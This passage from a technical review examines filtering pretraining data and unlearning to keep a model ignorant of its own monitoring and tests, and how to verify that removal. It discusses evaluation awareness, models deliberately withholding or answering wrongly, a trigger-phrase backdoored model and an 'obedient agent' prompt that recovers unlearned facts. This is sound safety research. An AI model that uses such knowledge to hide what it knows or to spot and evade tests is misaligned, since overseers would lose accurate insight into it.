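A good score can also mislead when the target documents are rare. Suppose that one document in 1,000 discusses how companies test their models, and that a classifier catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Out of a million documents, it would discard 950 of the 1,000 target documents and 9,990 harmless ones, and miss 50. Its $F_1$ would be 0.16, although the same classifier would score 0.97 on a test set with equal numbers of both kinds. The missed documents could matter a good deal if they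 contain a private fact, such as the name of a monitoring system, that only a handful of documents mention.

O'Brien and colleagues preferred removing too much text to removing too little. Their stronger filter did not use the classifier and discarded every document the keyword search flagged, which was 8.42% of the main pretraining data and 9.36% of the data for a shorter final phase. A weaker version used the classifier in the final phase only, which reduced the share removed there to 4.96%. They found no loss of unrelated abilities with either filter, but they warn that removing so much text could have effects that standard benchmarks miss.

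### Resistance to fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. When the models had to judge each possible answer to a biology question without seeing the others, those trained on filtered text scored about what they would have by guessing.

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of biology text they had removed, and the models' biology scores stayed low. Other researchers have undone safeguards added after pretraining within several hundred steps. Equally long fine-tuning on Wikipedia text left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia quickly defeated circuit breaking, a method related to RMU that scrambles a model's activations on unwanted text. Fine-tuning on unrelated text can revive knowledge that a model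 still holds, but the filtered models had very little knowledge of the removed subject.

These results call for some caution. The reported fine-tuning runs all used one learning rate, and in experiments on unlearned models, changing the rate could increase recovery from almost none to a large amount. An attack on the models' internal activations also raised their multiple-choice scores, although it failed on the harder questions without answer choices. The models were much less capable than frontier models and had no chat training, and the experiments covered only biology.

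O'Brien and colleagues also tested false documents, which both Millidge and Roger had considered. They had Claude rewrite the biology papers with subtle errors in one version and obvious errors in another, and added these versions to the last phase of training. This worked no better than filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess answers, and that scattered errors don't produce a coherent false belief. If so, a developer who wanted a model to believe something false about its own training would have to invent a consistent account and repeat it across many documents.

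To test how well the filtered models could use information in their context, the researchers wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers. The models did well when the prompt included the paper's abstract. Adding circuit breaking made them fail even with the abstract, but when the researchers also fine-tuned the models, no combination of defences stopped them from answering.

Anthropic's filter had a smaller effect. On questions about hazardous knowledge, where guessing gets 25%, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction, because they count only the part above guessing:

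$$\frac{33.7-30.8}{33.7-25} \approx 0.33$$

About two thirds of the measurable knowledge therefore remained. The team had chosen a filtering threshold that caused no significant loss on general knowledge, prose, code, science or mathematics, and a stricter one would have removed more. They did not test whether fine-tuning restores the knowledge that was removed. For future work, they suggest filtering out AI research papers that describe effective ways for a model to deceive its developers or sabotage their work, which is close to what Millidge wanted.

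O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts that come from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies. When others filtered toxic text out of training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, filtering should work well for the name of a company's test suite but much less well for a model's habit of suspecting that it is being tested, which doesn't depend on any particular document.

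### Removing text about AI systems

*Alignment Pretraining*, which studies whether training on text about misaligned AI makes a model misaligned, comes closest to testing Millidge's idea. Tice, O'Brien and their co-authors trained 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in how much text about AI their training data contained.

Their filter used a list of keywords and no classifier. It discarded any document containing certain terms, including "RLHF", "large language models", "OpenAI" and "HAL 9000". Other terms, such as "robot", counted only if the document also contained a negative word like "kills" or "deceives". The team required the list to catch all of 230 sample documents about conflict between humans and intelligent machines or other non-human beings, while flagging less than 10% of the training data. It flagged 9.30% of the main pretraining data and 7.88% of the final phase.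 Many of the flagged documents had little to do with AI safety. One was a podcast transcript, mostly an advertisement for a networking course, in which a guest mentioned conflict with another intelligent species. The team replaced the discarded documents by repeating ones that had passed the filter.

To measure behaviour, they wrote 4,174 short scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. For example, a model designing its successor could pass on its developers' goals or secretly pass on its own. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices on the 2,671 scenarios based on articles, blog posts and podcasts. "Added documents" are artificial texts, about 1% of the training data, in which an AI faces a similar choice and acts well.

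| Training data | Before post-training | After, no system prompt | After, told "You are an AI assistant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 35 | 41 |
| Filtered | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| Unfiltered, with added documents | 9 | 13 | 12 |
| Filtered, with added documents | 4 | 16 | 11 |

Filtering lowered the rate of misaligned choices by 14 points before post-training. After post-training, the gap was 4 points without a system prompt and 10 points when the prompt told the model that it was an AI assistant. That prompt raised the unfiltered model's rate by 6 points and barely affected the filtered model's. This may be because the unfiltered model had learned more about how AIs supposedly behave, and the prompt triggered those associations. However, each figure comes from a single training run, and the team could not afford to repeat the runs to see how much the results vary by chance.

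The filter reduced general ability only slightly. The filtered model averaged 0.48 over seven benchmarks, and the unfiltered one averaged 0.49. The largest drop, from 0.33 to 0.28, was on a test of how well a model handles the individual characters in words.

These experiments measured the models' choices and abilities, not their self-knowledge, and the prompts told the base models that they were AIs. In a personality test before post-training, the filtered model chose more answers associated with manipulativeness and psychopathy than the unfiltered one, which suggests that ignorance has a downside. The team thinks the filtered model had little idea how an AI system should behave, so its answers were closer to chance.

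### The case against filtering AI text

The researchers did not recommend this kind of filtering, because it made little difference after post-training once they had added good examples. They judged that the gain did not justify the complexity of filtering at scale or the risk of discarding useful text. They also said a rule-based filter like theirs was probably unsuitable for commercial models.

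*Alignment Pretraining* also suggests that some text about misbehaviour is useful. In many of the added documents, an AI considers a harmful action and decides against it. A filtered model has seen almost no examples of this, so it has probably learned little about why the harmful action would be wrong. The researchers made an exception for detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's chain of thought, since these could help a model work out when someone is watching. They suggested combining good examples with selective filtering of the most harmful material. In the Geodesic and Redwood trial, filtering reduced oversight-related knowledge while general machine-learning knowledge remained, which suggests that selective filtering is feasible.

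Some critics argue that filtering out all discussion of AI could make models less safe. Models learn much of what they know about which AI actions people consider good or bad from this text. A model that had never read about reward hacking might discover it less often in training, but if it did, it could learn something worse from the rewards than its developers intended.

Others object that the added documents covered the same scenarios as the test questions, so this similarity may explain part of their large effect. It is only a partial explanation, because the effect was just as large on 1,503 scenarios from a textbook for which the team had written no documents. Filtering also lowered the rate on those scenarios, from 40% to 22% before post-training.

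A more basic objection is that a capable system with its own goals would find power useful whether or not it had read stories about AI. Filtering might then remove the early signs of misalignment but not the danger. Models of this size can't carry out long plans, so experiments on them can't settle this. Some people who accept the results, however, think developers should both filter and add good examples, because adding them takes few resources and filtering still helps a little.

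### Stopping the data before language models existed

Instead of sorting documents by topic, a developer could train only on text written before a certain date. A model trained on text up to 2020 would lack detailed facts about current systems, and one trained on text up to 2000 would know nothing of chatbots like itself. Proponents say that post-training would also have to avoid teaching the missing facts, perhaps by teaching the model that it is a human. They expect that more capable models would need earlier cut-offs, since they could predict more about the years that followed. Even a cut-off of 2000 would leave in stories about thinking machines, which are much older than language models. HAL 9000, for example, dates from the 1960s.

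Nobody seems to have tried this to remove self-knowledge, but researchers have trained models on much older text for historical research and to study how models generalise. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, trained on 54 billion tokens published between 1700 and 1913. It compares base models on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a description. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and guessing gets about 25.

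| Model | Text up to | Parameters (billions) | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 | 43.3 | 36.1 |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 | 50.8 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 | 77.4 | 65.9 |

TypewriterLM did worse than GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model about a fifth of its size. Part of the gap comes from questions about things that didn't exist when its training text was written. Levine and colleagues trained a twin of talkie on modern web text with the same amount of computation, and removing such questions roughly halved the difference between talkie and its twin. Poor scans account for some of the rest. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions, and that simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

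For a developer, the more serious loss is in practical ability. Talkie could write short Python programs after seeing examples in its prompt, but the correct ones were all single lines or small changes to those examples. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, which they think would be enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. A 2015 cut-off would reduce ability much less than a 1930 one, but it would still leave out the software and events of the last decade. Nobody seems to have measured how the loss of self-knowledge compares with the loss of ability as the cut-off moves.

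Filtering training data by date didn't keep out all later knowledge. Talkie knew some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, although the team had used a classifier to remove text that looked too recent. Some documents had the wrong date, and some old books included modern introductions or footnotes. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and catalogue numbers from their texts, and mention an earlier model trained on nineteenth-century London text that still produced the phrase "Digitized by Google". A filter for self-knowledge would have to use a criterion much less definite than a date.

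### Models ignorant of one subject

D'Ambrosio, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Not Knowing*, tried to remove one subject and keep everything else. Their purpose was creativity, since newcomers to a field sometimes have ideas that experts miss. They made these "naive models" for four subjects: dental hygiene, vaccination, neuroevolution (designing neural networks by simulated evolution) and backpropagation (computing gradients during training). Every current language model learns using backpropagation, so that subject overlaps with self-knowledge.

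They trained one-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered with keywords and rules. For each subject, a person and a Claude model refined the rules together over several rounds, but the team still considered the filters imperfect. The boundaries of a subject were hard to draw. Fluoride, for example, belongs mostly to dental care but has other uses that the team wanted the model to know about. A filter for self-knowledge would have the same problem with a word like "benchmark".

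Training from scratch was too expensive for the seven-billion-parameter models, so the team started with a finished base model. They filtered only the supervised fine-tuning data and fine-tuned for two or three epochs longer than usual, until the model's score on the subject fell below a threshold. Models tend to lose knowledge that their training no longer uses. The models stayed coherent, whereas standard unlearning techniques had tended to make them incoherent or unwilling to answer.

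The naive models produced ideas that scored higher for novelty and usefulness than those of ordinary models. Telling an ordinary model to pretend it had never heard of the subject was a weak substitute. The results suggest that a small model can be ignorant of one subject and still reason about it.

These results are weaker evidence that the knowledge was gone. D'Ambrosio and colleagues say that their forgetting method may leave surface-level knowledge behind. They didn't need a guarantee, since a familiar idea from a naive model does no harm, but a safety developer would. Knowledge that fades during ordinary fine-tuning can stay in the weights for a long time after a model stops using it, so some of what these models seemed to forget may still have been there.

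### What post-training and deployment put back

Post-training can't bring back knowledge that a filtered model never had, but it can teach that knowledge directly. If Latent filtered mentions of its monitoring system out of the pretraining data, dialogues in which Pangolin gives its name and maker would teach the model those two facts but probably not the name of the monitoring system. With an unlearned model, the same dialogues might bring back all three. This is the main advantage of filtering for the narrow proposal, which allows the model to know what it is but not how its developer monitors it.

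The broader proposal conflicts with post-training, because example conversations with an assistant show how an AI behaves even when they never mention AI. *Alignment Pretraining* filtered only the data for its base models, then gave them all the same post-training on about 2.15 million conversations, including 302,406 from a collection of ChatGPT logs. Models that had read almost nothing about AI therefore learned how an AI talks from hundreds of thousands of examples.

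Models trained on old text show how hard this is to avoid. Levine and colleagues rejected ordinary chat data for one such model, talkie, because it would teach modern ideas of how an assistant should behave. They made their first training examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and letter-writing guides. But they then used Claude to judge talkie's answers when training it to follow instructions, and finished with artificial conversations between the two models. They accept that this shaped talkie's behaviour in modern ways, and a smaller version answered in bulleted lists after the training.

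Luo and colleagues used a stricter rule, allowing an answer into the fine-tuning data only if its words came from the old passage it was based on, apart from a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". In their view, removing modern facts or asking a modern model to imitate old prose isn't enough, because modern habits remain in the choice of words. Even so, a Claude model wrote the questions for their first 1,000 examples, which people then checked. A commercial developer could hardly accept such limits, since its assistant has to discuss software, medicine and current events in modern language.

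Filtering documents also can't prevent a model from developing evaluation awareness during reinforcement learning on graded tasks. A developer could make the tasks look more like real use, but the model might then start treating real use as a test.

A deployed model gets most of the remaining facts from system prompts, documents and web searches, and filtering protects against this no better than unlearning does. Pangolin could read about Latent's tests in a news story published after its training ended, which no filter on its training data could have removed.

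## Testing whether the knowledge is gone

A model's own answers are weak evidence that its self-knowledge has been removed. Unlearned models that gave wrong answers have given the right ones again after developers fine-tuned them, rounded their weights or reworded the question. Researchers have developed stricter tests using historical dates, news stories, invented authors and hazardous biology, but nobody seems to have run one on self-knowledge.

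### What it means to remove a fact

Deeb and Roger define removal by imagining that the fact had been different. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, every document that mentions the year would say 1949, and training on those documents would produce slightly different weights. An unlearning method removes the fact if, after applying it to both models, nobody can tell from the weights which year the documents gave. The two sets of weights may still differ because training is partly random, but the difference can't depend on the year.

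In symbols, the method has removed the fact if

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

Here $Y$ is the answer (1948 or 1949), $\theta$ are the weights after training, and $U(\theta)$ are the weights after unlearning. The mutual information $I$ measures, in bits, how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If both years are equally likely beforehand, $I$ is 1 when the weights determine the year and 0 when they carry no information about it.

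Nobody can calculate this for a real model. It would mean pretraining again on altered documents, probably many times, and finding every trace of the answer in billions of numbers. What a tester can do is try to extract the answer. If some method gets the right year from the weights with probability $p$, where $p$ is at least one half, the weights must carry at least

$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

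bits about it. At $p = 0.9$ this is 0.53 bits, and at $p = 0.5$ it is zero. The formula gives only a minimum, so a successful extraction proves that information remains, but a failed one may mean that the tester used the wrong method.

A single question also has only one true answer, so testers measure accuracy over many questions instead of over many possible worlds. Deeb and Roger treat high accuracy on the held-out facts V, after retraining on the other facts T, as proof that the weights carry a lot of information. They treat accuracy near guessing as a sign that the weights probably carry little. A developer should then look for the unlearning method

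$$U^* = \arg\min_U \; \max_{\text{Attack}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(T,V)}\Big[\text{Accuracy}_V\big(\text{Attack}_T(U_{T\cup V}(\theta))\big)\Big]$$

which gives the lowest accuracy against the most successful attack, averaged over ways of splitting the facts. Real tests try a handful of attacks, so they can underestimate that maximum.

The criterion applies only to facts that are practically impossible to guess. A model that has lost the organisation's founding date can still rule out implausible ones.

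*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey, uses a different standard called true forgetting, which requires the unlearned model to be equivalent to one retrained without the forget set. The survey ranks weakening internal representations below this, and merely suppressing answers below that. None of the families of methods it reviewed reached true forgetting. A model with no information about the year would still fail this standard if it produced gibberish when asked for it, because a retrained model wouldn't do that.

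### Six kinds of test

In the table, a model passes if the erased knowledge doesn't appear and fails if it does.

| Test | What a pass shows | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | The model doesn't favour the right option in this format | The model can still use the fact, unless it guessed |
| Open-ended questions | Ordinary users are unlikely to see the fact | The model can still state the fact, unless it guessed |
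| Probes of activations | This probe can't read the fact while the model processes these prompts | The activations contain the fact, unless the probe learned it in its own training |
| Relearning at a fixed budget | The fact doesn't return at this strength, or the model is too damaged to learn | The fact returns with little training, though some of it may be new learning |
| Retraining on T (RTT) | V doesn't return under the settings tried | V was still in the weights, provided T doesn't help a model guess it |
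| Comparison with a reference model | The model resembles one that never learned the fact, on the questions asked | Knowledge remains, or unlearning damaged the model |

### Prompts and answer formats

A single direct question is the easiest test for an unlearned model to pass. In *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) scored models by how much of the correct answer appeared in their replies. A version of Llama 2 that had unlearned Harry Potter scored 0.57, against 0.97 for the original. When the researchers added an instruction to play an absolutely obedient agent, the score rose to 0.78. With the same instruction, a Llama 3 model that had learned to refuse questions about 30 public figures rose from 0.46 to 0.81, slightly above the original model's 0.79. Automatically optimised suffixes often recovered less of the answer than this plain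 instruction, so a more elaborate attack isn't necessarily a stricter test.

The result also depends on how the tester reads the answer. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) used an optimised prompt to recover knowledge of hazardous biology. Accuracy was 53.9% when they took the option letter with the highest probability, but 26.3% when they checked what the model wrote freely. After fine-tuning, the models also recovered much less when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answers' full text than when they compared those of the letters, especially if the models had been unlearned with NPO.

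In another test, Feng and colleagues measured how short a prompt could be and still make the model give the correct answer. Which method looked better depended on the format. When the model had to write the answer, RMU made extraction harder than in the original model, while NPO tended to make it easier. Feng and colleagues recommend reporting results for every format in which people will use the model.

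### Reading the model's activations

A probe is a small model trained to detect a fact in another model's activations. It can find knowledge that never appears in the output. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do LLMs Really Forget? Hidden-State Leakage in Model Unlearning and How to Fix it* how knowledge can be present in a model's activations but absent from its output.

At the last step, a language model multiplies its final activations by a matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change them. Unlearning can therefore adjust the matrix until some direction in the activations adds the same amount to every score. Anything the model represents along that direction no longer affects its answers, but it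 is still in the activations. Reisizadeh and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the answers can carry no information about a fact while the activations carry any amount.

In one example, models that had unlearned a news story with three different methods were asked in what year Paul O'Grady hosted Elton John and David Furnish's stag party. They answered 2004, 2001 and 2000. Probes that read the activations three layers before the end gave the correct year, 2005, each time.

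The probe has to be powerful enough to find any knowledge that remains. After RMU, simple linear probes that pick an answer option had suggested successful forgetting, but probes that write out an answer recovered a good deal of the knowledge. A more powerful probe is also more likely to learn answers during its own training. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained their probes on part of the forget set and tested them on the rest, but this prevents the problem only if the two parts are independent, and news stories often overlap.

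Even a good probe measures only what the model computes in response to particular prompts, and the weights can hold more. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) estimates how much information about the erased examples remains in the activations. Gradient-based methods left 0.41 bits in one Llama model, while RMU left much less and a retrained model had almost none. Deeb and Roger recovered most of the knowledge RMU had hidden, whether the model had learned it in pretraining or in fine-tuning. RMU scrambles activations on the erased topic, so a low estimate after RMU is weak evidence that the weights no longer hold the knowledge.

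Unlearning directly against probes doesn't solve this. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a model so that probes at several layers would fail. After retraining on a small part of the erased news, the model scored 19% lower on questions about that news than one unlearned with sharpness-aware minimization, which seeks flat regions of the loss. This is a modest improvement for a method that aims to erase the information itself.

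### Relearning at a fixed budget

A fixed-budget test compares unlearning methods by giving every unlearned model the same small amount of retraining. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, fine-tuned each model on 50 documents from the forget set for five passes, at one learning rate and with a limit of 500 steps. They measured how many percentage points of accuracy each model regained.

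The table shows results, in per cent, for five of the twelve methods on Llama 3.1 8B. ATU trains the model to move its internal representation away from the erased concept. Before unlearning, the model scored 69.8% on hazardous biology and 65.7% on general knowledge, where guessing would score 25%.

| Method | Biology after unlearning | Biology after relearning | Gain | General knowledge after unlearning |
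|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 32.9 | 69.4 | 36.5 | 64.7 |
| NPO | 52.9 | 69.4 | 16.5 | 62.9 |
| DPO | 64.1 | 69.8 | 5.7 | 64.1 |
| ATU | 69.8 | 70.5 | 0.7 | 65.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7 | 24.7 | 0.0 | 26.8 |

A tester has to report accuracy before unlearning, after unlearning and after relearning, along with some measure of general ability, because the gain from relearning doesn't show on its own how well a method works. Gradient ascent and ATU have the smallest gains, but gradient ascent had reduced the model to guessing on every subject, and ATU hadn't made it forget anything. DPO's gain is about a sixth of RMU's, though both models regained nearly everything they had lost.

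Ataee and Triantafillou acknowledge the problem with collapsed models and propose detecting it by measuring how much unlearning has changed the model's sensitivity to different kinds of text. Where sensitivity to ordinary encyclopaedia text had changed a lot, the apparent resistance came from damage. They also found that models whose sensitivity to the erased text had changed most tended to regain the most knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.65 over 11 models. Part of that correlation is probably automatic, because a model can only regain knowledge it has lost.

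Ten of the twelve methods failed to make Qwen3 32B, the largest model tested, forget. They left its biology accuracy at about 83%, compared with 82% for the original model, and relearning added almost nothing. A developer who looked only at the relearning result would mistakenly conclude that these methods were extremely robust.

Testing with a fixed budget also reveals little about stronger attacks. Ataee and Triantafillou tried only one learning rate, a cautious one, and they claim only that the test ranks models, not that it measures absolute robustness. Even the ranking might change with a different learning rate, since a small change can turn almost no recovery into a large one. The comparison also has no model that never learned the biology, so it can't show how much of a gain is new learning. For RMU, probably very little is, because new learning from 50 documents would hardly bring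 accuracy back to within half a point of the original.

### When the test teaches the answer

Feng and colleagues argue that many published tests add information to the model and then treat it as knowledge the model failed to forget. In one experiment they used Phi-1.5, a small model that predates TOFU and so could know nothing about TOFU's invented authors. They fine-tuned it on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about these authors, and its accuracy on the remaining questions rose considerably. If someone had first "unlearned" the authors from this model, the same rise in a relearning test would have looked like the knowledge coming back.

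Feng and colleagues attribute the improvement to accidental patterns in the questions. For instance, right and wrong options may differ in style in ways that a model can pick up. Their set has ten questions for each author, so some of the improvement may come from real links between questions about the same person. Either effect would mislead a tester about whether the knowledge is gone.

Their argument about prompts rests on a calculation. An earlier study had found a prefix of 100 tokens that made an unlearned model answer about 55% of some 1,300 biology questions correctly. Naming one option out of four takes 2 bits, so those answers amount to

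$$1300 \times 2 \times 0.55 \approx 1430 \text{ bits}$$

The model's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so each token in the prefix can carry about 15 bits. 100 tokens can carry about 1,500 bits, which is in principle enough to hold all the answers.

This shows only that the prefix could hold the answers. The earlier researchers had optimised it on fewer than ten questions, and it could hardly have acquired 1,300 answers from those. Feng and colleagues therefore trained a copy of a small Llama on the test questions until it had practically memorised them, then used the copy to optimise a prefix. With this prefix, the ordinary Llama's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that the prefix had brought in knowledge from the copy. But the ordinary Llama already knew some biology, and the prefix may have helped it use that knowledge. Comparing this prefix with one optimised without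 the memorising copy would separate the two explanations.

They propose limiting the information a test may add by stating an "injection budget" in advance. They admit that their ways of measuring the added information are rough. Nobody has a good method for counting the bits that a fine-tuning run puts into a model.

The objection applies most strongly to optimised prompts and to retraining on text closely related to the erased facts. It is much weaker for the results on historical dates, because those facts are independent of one another. The usual check is to give the same retraining to a model that was never trained on the facts, as Deeb and Roger did with their random birthdays. They had no such control for facts from pretraining, because every Llama model has been trained on text about the twentieth century. A control for those facts would require a model trained on data with them filtered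 out.

### What retraining on T can miss

A model can pass RTT and still have the knowledge. Deeb and Roger give the example of an unlearning method that hides each fact in a different part of the model, so that retraining on some facts would uncover only those. They think RTT works well against current methods, but a method built to beat the test might work this way. Layered unlearning already does this to some extent, since retraining on one part of the forget set left another part blocked. A random split would probably have revealed the blocked knowledge, because T would have included facts from every part.

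RTT also can't test whether a skill has been removed. A tester can divide 785 dates into two independent groups, but Deeb and Roger see no way to do this with the ability to write code. The same problem applies to a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested.

The test also takes a lot of computation, because the tester has to repeat the retraining at several learning rates and on several splits. On a frontier model, each run would be a substantial training job.

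They also concede that safety may not require removal, because making a fact hard enough to reach might suffice. They still aim for removal because testers who try to measure resistance to prompts directly tend to overestimate it, having seen too few of the prompts that an attacker might try.

### Comparison with a reference model

TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, includes a test that compares the unlearned model with a reference model trained only on the retained authors. For each question, a tester calculates the probability each model assigns to false answers relative to a true one. According to *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026), the unlearned model passes if a statistical comparison of these numbers gives a p-value above 0.1, meaning it found no clear difference. The paper criticizes the test for covering only the questions asked, since the same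 information may be accessible by some other route.

A high p-value is also easier to get with fewer questions. Two quite different models can look the same on 20 questions and clearly different on 2,000. A developer who wants to show that two models are alike should instead say how large a difference would matter, and show that the data rule out a difference that large.

*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) proposes comparing activations as well as answers. Some difference is normal because two training runs never give identical models, so the paper recommends checking whether the difference looks random or structured. A structured difference may be a trace of the erased data.

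A second Pangolin, trained from scratch on data without the facts Latent wanted to remove, would be the ideal reference model. But Latent could release that model instead of unlearning anything, so a full-size reference model is useful mainly for research. A developer could more realistically train a pair of small models, test the unlearning method on them, and assume that the result carries over to the large model.

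### Why self-knowledge is harder to test

Deeb and Roger could draw on hundreds of dates because the twentieth century has plenty of events. A model knows far fewer separate facts about itself. Suppose Latent manages to write 60 independent questions about Pangolin, such as the name of its monitoring system and the month in which its training ended. The uncertainty in a measured accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent questions (at the usual 95% level) is about

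$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The 95% margin of error on an accuracy $p$ is largest at $p = 0.5$. Deeb and Roger tested 314 questions, 157 in each of two splits, so their margin is at most 5.5 percentage points. With 60 questions, it would be at most 12.7 points.

Suppose that, after unlearning and retraining, Pangolin scores exactly 25% on four-option questions, the score expected from guessing. The uncertainty is 11 points, so its true accuracy could be as high as 36%. A model that knew about nine of the 60 facts and guessed the rest would score that well. If one of those nine were the name of the monitoring system, the unlearning would have failed to remove the most important fact.

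Chen, Zhang and colleagues used fewer questions, 35 for Harry Potter and 16 for one of their TOFU models. By the same formula, the uncertainty could reach 17 points for Harry Potter and 24 for the TOFU model.

RTT would make the shortage worse. Putting four fifths of the questions in T would leave only 12 for V, so Latent would have to repeat the test with five different splits to evaluate on all 60. T would then contain 48 facts, compared with Deeb and Roger's 628, so the retraining might be too weak to uncover anything.

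Asking each question in 15 wordings doesn't help, because the answers depend on the same fact. Related facts cause the same trouble to a lesser degree. If questions come in groups of $m$ and answers within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of questions is

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With 12 groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, the 60 questions are worth only 20, and the uncertainty rises to 22 points.

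Correlated facts also undermine the logic of RTT, and most of what a model knows about itself is correlated. If T tells Pangolin that Latent made it, Pangolin can use what it remembers about Latent to answer other questions, including some in V. A high score on V would then show that Pangolin can reason from T, which is worrying for Latent but isn't evidence that unlearning left the facts tested in V in the weights.

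Facts also differ in how easily they leak. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, measured how entangled facts about Harry Potter and US senators were with a model's other knowledge. Before unlearning, models recalled the more entangled facts more often, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. After an unlearning method that replaces the answers with generic ones, the correlation was weaker but still positive. After gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original model, it turned negative, between −0.14 and −0.25. The effects are modest, but they mean that a test made up only of obscure facts could make one method look better than it is and another look worse. Latent would need questions about both well-known and obscure facts, and it has few obscure ones to choose from.

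The answers to many questions are also easy to guess. Any recent model that realises it is a chatbot would say that human feedback shaped it and that its makers test it for safety. A model asked which company made it could name one of the handful of best-known developers and have a fair chance of being right. A test made up of such questions can't show removal, because a model that never learned the answers would also do well. The proper baseline is the reference model's score, but nobody has a reference model for most self-knowledge.

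### A model that withholds what it knows

Pangolin might also know the answer and not give it. This is a particular risk with self-knowledge, because a model that recognises a test of its self-knowledge has the ability being tested. Silence is poor evidence that the knowledge is gone. The Qwen model that stopped mentioning tests still marked its answers when it recognised one.

Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapted a police technique to look for withheld knowledge. An examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible false ones and watches for a stronger reaction to the true one. Dingeto's method does this with multiple-choice options:

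1. Take questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything.
2. Record the activations at the last token of each option, and subtract the average for the wrong options from the activations for the right one.
3. Average these differences over all the questions, which gives a single direction in the activations.
4. For a new question, see which option lies furthest along that direction, and take it as the one the model recognises.

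Dingeto then told eight models to answer wrongly on purpose. The method still picked out the right option 70% to 87% of the time, compared with 28% to 40% on questions the models couldn't answer. For a model trained to give wrong answers unless a certain phrase appeared in the prompt, the figures were 85% and 30%.

The direction seems to influence which answers models choose. When Dingeto added it to the activations of a wrong option, Gemma 2 chose that option 19% of the time. Adding random directions of the same size had almost no effect (0.5%).

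After unlearning with RMU or NPO, the score fell to about the same level as for questions the models had never been able to answer. Dingeto calls this erasure, meaning that no prompt, password or trigger brings the answer back. Fine-tuning often does bring it back, so knowledge that Dingeto counts as erased may still be in the weights. The method can tell deliberate silence from an inability to answer, but a low score doesn't show that the fact is gone. Dingeto also warns that training a model to obscure what it recognises would defeat the method.

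RTT can also detect some withheld knowledge. In Deeb and Roger's work, retraining quickly recovered birthdays that a model was selectively withholding. Latent would want to run both tests on Pangolin, because its activations could show that it was holding back an answer, and retraining might make it give the answer.

### The strongest feasible test

Much of the difficulty comes from having too few independent facts that nobody can guess, but Latent could create more. Before pretraining, it could assign random values to its internal tests, audit dates and software versions, and include documents that mention them in the training data. If it drew each value from four candidates, a model that had lost the fact would pick the true one no more often than any of the other three. The three unused candidates would replace a reference model. This would bring Deeb and Roger's criterion close to usable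 in practice, because the answer could have been different.

With 400 such facts, the test might run as follows:

1. Latent writes down which facts it will remove, and says that it means to remove them from the weights, not just make them harder to reach. Deeb and Roger recommend stating this for any unlearning method.
2. It checks that Pangolin knows the facts before unlearning, since otherwise there is nothing to remove.
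3. After unlearning, people who took no part in it question Pangolin in several formats and languages, many times per question. They also test its general ability and read its activations.
4. They run RTT on five splits, so that every fact serves once in V, and sweep over learning rates. They repeat the retraining with ordinary text and school maths, and run everything on the original model as well.
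5. They test the compressed versions that Latent plans to deploy, and test again after every later round of training.
6. Latent counts the most successful attack, and claims removal only if the upper end of the uncertainty range is below a limit that it set beforehand.

If accuracy on the 400 facts were 25% after the most successful attack, the uncertainty would be about 4 percentage points. Latent could then say that, as measured by these attacks, Pangolin very probably retained fewer than 6% of the facts. Choosing the best of many attacks raises the score a little by luck, so the test is slightly too strict, which is better for a safety claim than being too lenient.

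The planted facts stand in for the real ones, but they would resemble the name of a monitoring system, which a few documents mention, much more than the name of Pangolin's maker, which thousands mention. Passing the test would support the narrow proposal, in which Latent removes only details of its tests and oversight. It would give almost no evidence about whether the same method could remove the knowledge that Pangolin is a language model. Latent could also plant facts only in a model it had not yet trained, and a determined attacker might use a method that nobody had tried.

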